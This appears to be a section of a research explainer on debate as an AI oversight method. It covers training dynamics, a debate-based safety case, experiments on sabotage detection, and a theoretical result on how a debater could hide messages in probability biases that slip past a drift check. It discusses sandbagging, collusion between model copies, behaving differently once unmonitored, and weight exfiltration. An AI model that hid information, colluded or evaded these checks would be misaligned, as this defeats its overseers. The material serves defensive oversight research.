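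Random sampling is the least demanding to train. For prover-estimator debate, a developer would probably have to update the challenger more often than the simulator. Guan and Hou used a five-to-one ratio, but their small models still learned little.

A developer can measure how far the challenger lags by freezing the simulator, training a copy of the challenger against it for much longer, and comparing the two challengers. If the original defeats 80% of false answers and the copy defeats 95%, the original was far from its best response, and the simulator earned some of its recent reward by exploiting the original's weakness.

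Training can also cycle through the same strategies. The simulator might hide errors in quotations until the challenger learns to open every source, then switch to hiding them in statistics. Once the challenger stops checking quotations, the simulator could return to those. Each model would keep improving against its latest opponent without getting better overall. Keeping old simulators in the pool of opponents makes such cycles less likely, because the challenger continues to train against their strategies.

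### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. It has four main claims, listed here with some ways each could fail.

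| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training never tries the better strategies, or the agent holds back |
| Doing well in the game means that the agent is mostly honest | Obfuscated arguments win, people answer badly, or the two models collude |
| The agent won't become much less honest in deployment | It meets new kinds of question, or behaves differently once it detects that training is over |
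| The setting tolerates some errors | A single bad output does great harm |

UK AISI's published summary divides the work into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards the behaviour people want. To achieve it, debate needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee about exploration. Inner alignment means that the trained model behaves that way. The case relies on continued training during deployment to achieve this, and only where the stakes are low.

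#### Exploration

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. If the challenger disputes a missing quotation once in 10,000 opportunities, it has less than a 10% chance of doing so even once in 1,000 debates where that would win. A developer can help by showing the challenger traces with planted omissions and the right objections before self-play begins.

A model might also avoid a behaviour on purpose. If it can predict that training will reinforce honest answers, and it has some reason to keep giving dishonest ones to certain questions, it could avoid ever answering those questions honestly. Planted examples are less effective against this, because the model can imitate them and still avoid the same behaviour elsewhere.

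Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse this kind of problem with the tools economists use to design contracts and auctions. They study AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, and assume that an agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one. A correct objection therefore proves that a challenger could find the error, but a challenger that stays silent may be either unable to find it or concealing that ability. More tests of the same kind won't show which of these explains a low catch rate.

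#### Collusion

Two models in a zero-sum game can't increase their combined reward by ignoring each other's errors when they swap roles between debates, because their rewards always sum to zero. Any incentive to collude would have to come from elsewhere, such as a shared preference for a particular false conclusion. Two copies of one model are likely to share any preference that one of them has.

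Training works against such an agreement because a challenger that objects gets more reward than one that stays silent. But this again depends on exploration, since training can't reinforce a successful objection if no copy ever breaks the agreement.

Bergemann and colleagues include two relevant remedies among their stylised examples: coupling the agents' rewards to make them compete, and scoring each agent against its peers. A developer can also look for collusion directly by planting the same errors in traces by different models. If a challenger finds 90% of them in traces by another company's model but only 60% in traces by a copy of itself, the pairing is making it miss errors. The cause could be shared blind spots rather than shared aims, but the developer should use a different challenger in either case.

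#### Change after training

A model that answers honestly while people check disputes may behave differently once they stop. In the safety case, training therefore continues during deployment, with people still settling some disputes. This limits how far behaviour can drift before training corrects it, but it can't undo what the model did in the meantime.

Suppose an agent begins to sabotage one output in 1,000, and staff thoroughly audit a random 1% of outputs. On average, the agent will have produced 100 sabotaged outputs by the time staff audit one of them. A company might tolerate 100 misleading experiments spread over many months, but not even one attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server.

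This makes the fourth claim the most restrictive. It also assumes that the deployment rules stay in force, although a capable agent might interfere with the training process or persuade staff to relax the rules. Access controls and monitoring have to prevent that, since debate can't protect the computers it runs on.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested the complete protocol with language models, from written trace to one-line check. The closest experiments each test some of its parts.

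The best-known results date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was assigned a side at random. They also did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters could see text that the judge couldn't, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

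Both experiments gave the judge a whole debate to read and tested whether opposition helps a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues' result depends heavily on the passage being hidden from the judge. In the caffeine review, anyone may open the trial report, and the checker is limited by time rather than by access to it.

More recent work uses much stronger models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code and logic with a judge weaker than the debaters. Debate did better than the baselines once the judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 debaters with an Opus 4.5 judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debaters with a Gemini 3 Flash judge.

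It makes sense that a judge who has to follow an argument needs a minimum level of ability. That minimum might matter less for a checker who only has to test one line, but nobody has measured this. The models in each named pair also come from the same developer and are close in ability, so the pairs provide little evidence about judges who are much weaker than the models they judge.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported a less encouraging result. The work was part of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. It used Auditing Sabotage Bench, which is based on nine AI safety papers. The judge has to tell a real research codebase from one that someone has subtly sabotaged, a task people do badly. Adding debate gave a model judge little or no benefit over working alone.

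Yudelson and colleagues had more success with agents that worked in parallel, each investigating one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The parallel agents scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge, which means they would order roughly nine more pairs in every 100 correctly, but even this difference was within the noise.

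The task is close to what the safety case has to prevent, so the lack of benefit from debate matters. But sabotaged code, unlike a trace, doesn't have to include what a careful judge would conclude about each part, so the challenger has no false line to name. The challenger has to argue instead that something in the codebase is suspicious, and the judge has to weigh that argument. The narrow investigations are closer to the protocol because they replace one large judgement with several small ones.

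Two experiments described earlier come closer to the protocol in other ways. Shao and colleagues trained one model to criticise proofs and another to check the criticism. Guan and Hou trained both players in prover-estimator debate.

| Experiment | Written steps | Trained challenger | Check on one step | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, as judges in part of the study |
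| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Yudelson and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Proofs, not a judge's procedure | Yes | No, a model checks each full criticism | Yes, early in training |
| Guan and Hou | Subclaims | Yes | Yes, by a stronger model | No |

Irving has argued that follow-on oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more studies with human participants and datasets built to probe the problem. A sample-size calculation supports his argument. If only one question in 20 allows an obfuscated argument, even a strategy that always wins on those questions changes a judge's overall accuracy by at most five points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, such as an improvement from 70% to 75%, an experiment needs about 1,250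 independent questions in each condition. An experiment that used only questions that allow obfuscated arguments would need far fewer.

A first test of the complete protocol could use reviews for which experts have already worked out the correct results. The developer would assign the simulator true answers on half the questions and false answers on the rest, then compare the protocol with a person who spends the same time reading the trace alone. Without that comparison, a good result might only show that the task was easy.

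### Correct verdicts with hidden messages

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, raises a different objection. Even if the challenger is honest and the verdict is right, the simulator can choose among many acceptable ways of defending its answer and use that choice to pursue another aim. For example, a model debating whether a bridge is unsafe could correctly prove that it is, but select evidence that subtly blames poor maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

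The paper calculates how much a simulator could reveal this way in the 2023 protocol for varying human answers. To signal a hidden yes-or-no fact, the simulator adds a small amount Δ to every probability it states if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Each entry in the trace then becomes slightly more or less likely to read "yes".

One theorem shows that a bias Δ below 1/(16*d*), where *d* sets the checker's tolerance, barely affects who wins. The simulator's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the judge's procedure answers yes. Another theorem shows that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of lines, until the trace has revealed most of the secret. So doubling the bias reveals about four times as much, and a longer trace reveals more.

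How serious this is depends on the tolerance. With the protocol's published constants and *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A reader who knows the honest probabilities can try to work out the hidden fact from 400 lines on which people are evenly split. The reader counts the yes entries and compares the total with 200.

| Bias on each line | Lines | Reader guesses the hidden fact correctly |
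|---|---|---|
| 1/2,400 | 400 | 50.7% |
| 1/2,400 | 5.76 million | 97.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 400 | 97.7% |

At the published tolerance, the caffeine review would reveal almost nothing, but each dispute would require about 20 million human answers. A developer who widens the tolerance to ten points needs only 185 people, but also lets the simulator shift every line by five points with little risk, so the review would reveal more.

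A person reading the review wouldn't notice a shift of this size, but another model might, so the main risk is that one AI system passes information to another through records that people have approved. The leak also requires lines where people disagree, because the simulator has no room to adjust its probability on a mechanical line or one where everyone gives the same answer.

Rewarding the simulator for accurate probabilities may not solve the problem, because it may value the hidden aim more than the extra reward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* instead gives the challenger a second kind of objection, called a drift challenge. The challenger can claim that the simulator's last *W* probabilities were off in one direction on average, even if none was far enough off to lose a dispute by itself.

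With this addition, an unbiased simulator defending a true answer still wins at least three times in five, while one with a bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most once in 150. A bias below 1/(16*d*) is otherwise harmless to the simulator, and the new limit is lower than that only when the window exceeds 256 lines. With a window of 1,024 lines, the limit is half of 1/(16*d*), and a bias just below it reveals about a quarter as much as one just below 1/(16*d*).

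If 185 people answer each query in a window of 100 lines, the checker needs 18,500 answers, which would reveal an average bias of about one point. Checking a single line to within one point takes almost the same number of answers, so the window spreads the work over many lines without reducing it.

The drift challenge also catches only biases that point in the same direction. A simulator could raise its probabilities on odd lines and lower them on even ones when the fact is true, and do the reverse when it is false. The biases would average to zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the fact. The paper presents its remedy as a limit on the strategy it studied, not as a way to make traces confidential. It also suggests shorter debates, restricted access to the traces and less precise probabilities, each of which would need its own analysis.

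This result is consistent with the 2023 theorem, which guarantees only that the honest side will usually win. But it is a reason not to treat a correct verdict as proof that the whole trace is harmless. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that a current model does this in a debate. Rewarding a model for winning also gives it no reason to adopt a hidden aim, so any such aim would have to come from elsewhere in its training.

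### How much a guarantee can settle

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. By then Irving was chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky began by claiming that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could solve "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

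Their opening disagreement matters for these guarantees because the theorems leave so much for institutions to do. A company has to recruit qualified checkers, keep planting errors after the system seems reliable, and withdraw a product when its challenger starts to miss errors. A proof that honest play wins offers little protection if no company would do this under commercial pressure, but if some would, the remaining technical problems become worth solving. Records from real deployments might resolve that disagreement, but more theorems about debate wouldn't.

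### Signs that a deployment is working

Rewards during training are poor evidence that the protocol works, since a simulator can win either because its answer is right or because its opponent is weak. A developer needs tests whose correct answers don't depend on either model.

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Simulator's win rate when assigned true answers, compared with false ones | The gap shrinks as training continues or traces get longer |
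| Share of planted errors caught in live traces | It falls, or differs greatly between types of line |
| Share of objections that people uphold | It falls, so that users start to ignore objections |
| Errors in a random sample of accepted answers | They are more common than the planned use can tolerate |
| Catch rate of an outside challenger on the same traces | It finds errors that the usual challenger accepts |
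| Average signed gap between stated probabilities and people's answers | It stays on one side of zero, or depends on a fact outside the question |
| Accuracy compared with a lone judge given equal human time | The protocol does no better |

The sample of accepted answers matters most, because users rely on these answers. Experts have to check them in full, without seeing the challenger's response. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reaching the same confidence in a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. If the answers are literature reviews that each take an expert several days to check, even 300 is a lot of work, so a developer may have to pool audits over several months and assume that the models haven't changed much during that time.

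Planted errors take less work than full audits and give a faster warning. If the developer plants 100 errors a week and the challenger normally catches 90% of them, a fall to 75% would be clear within a week. The simulator and challenger shouldn't be able to tell planted errors from natural ones. A challenger that recognises the tests could catch every planted error and stay silent about natural ones, and only the full audits would reveal this.

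The developer should set the limits before deployment and decide who has the authority to act on them. For the caffeine review, one rule might be that if experts find more than three wrong conclusions in 300 accepted reviews, people go back to checking every review until the developer retrains the challenger and repeats the audit.
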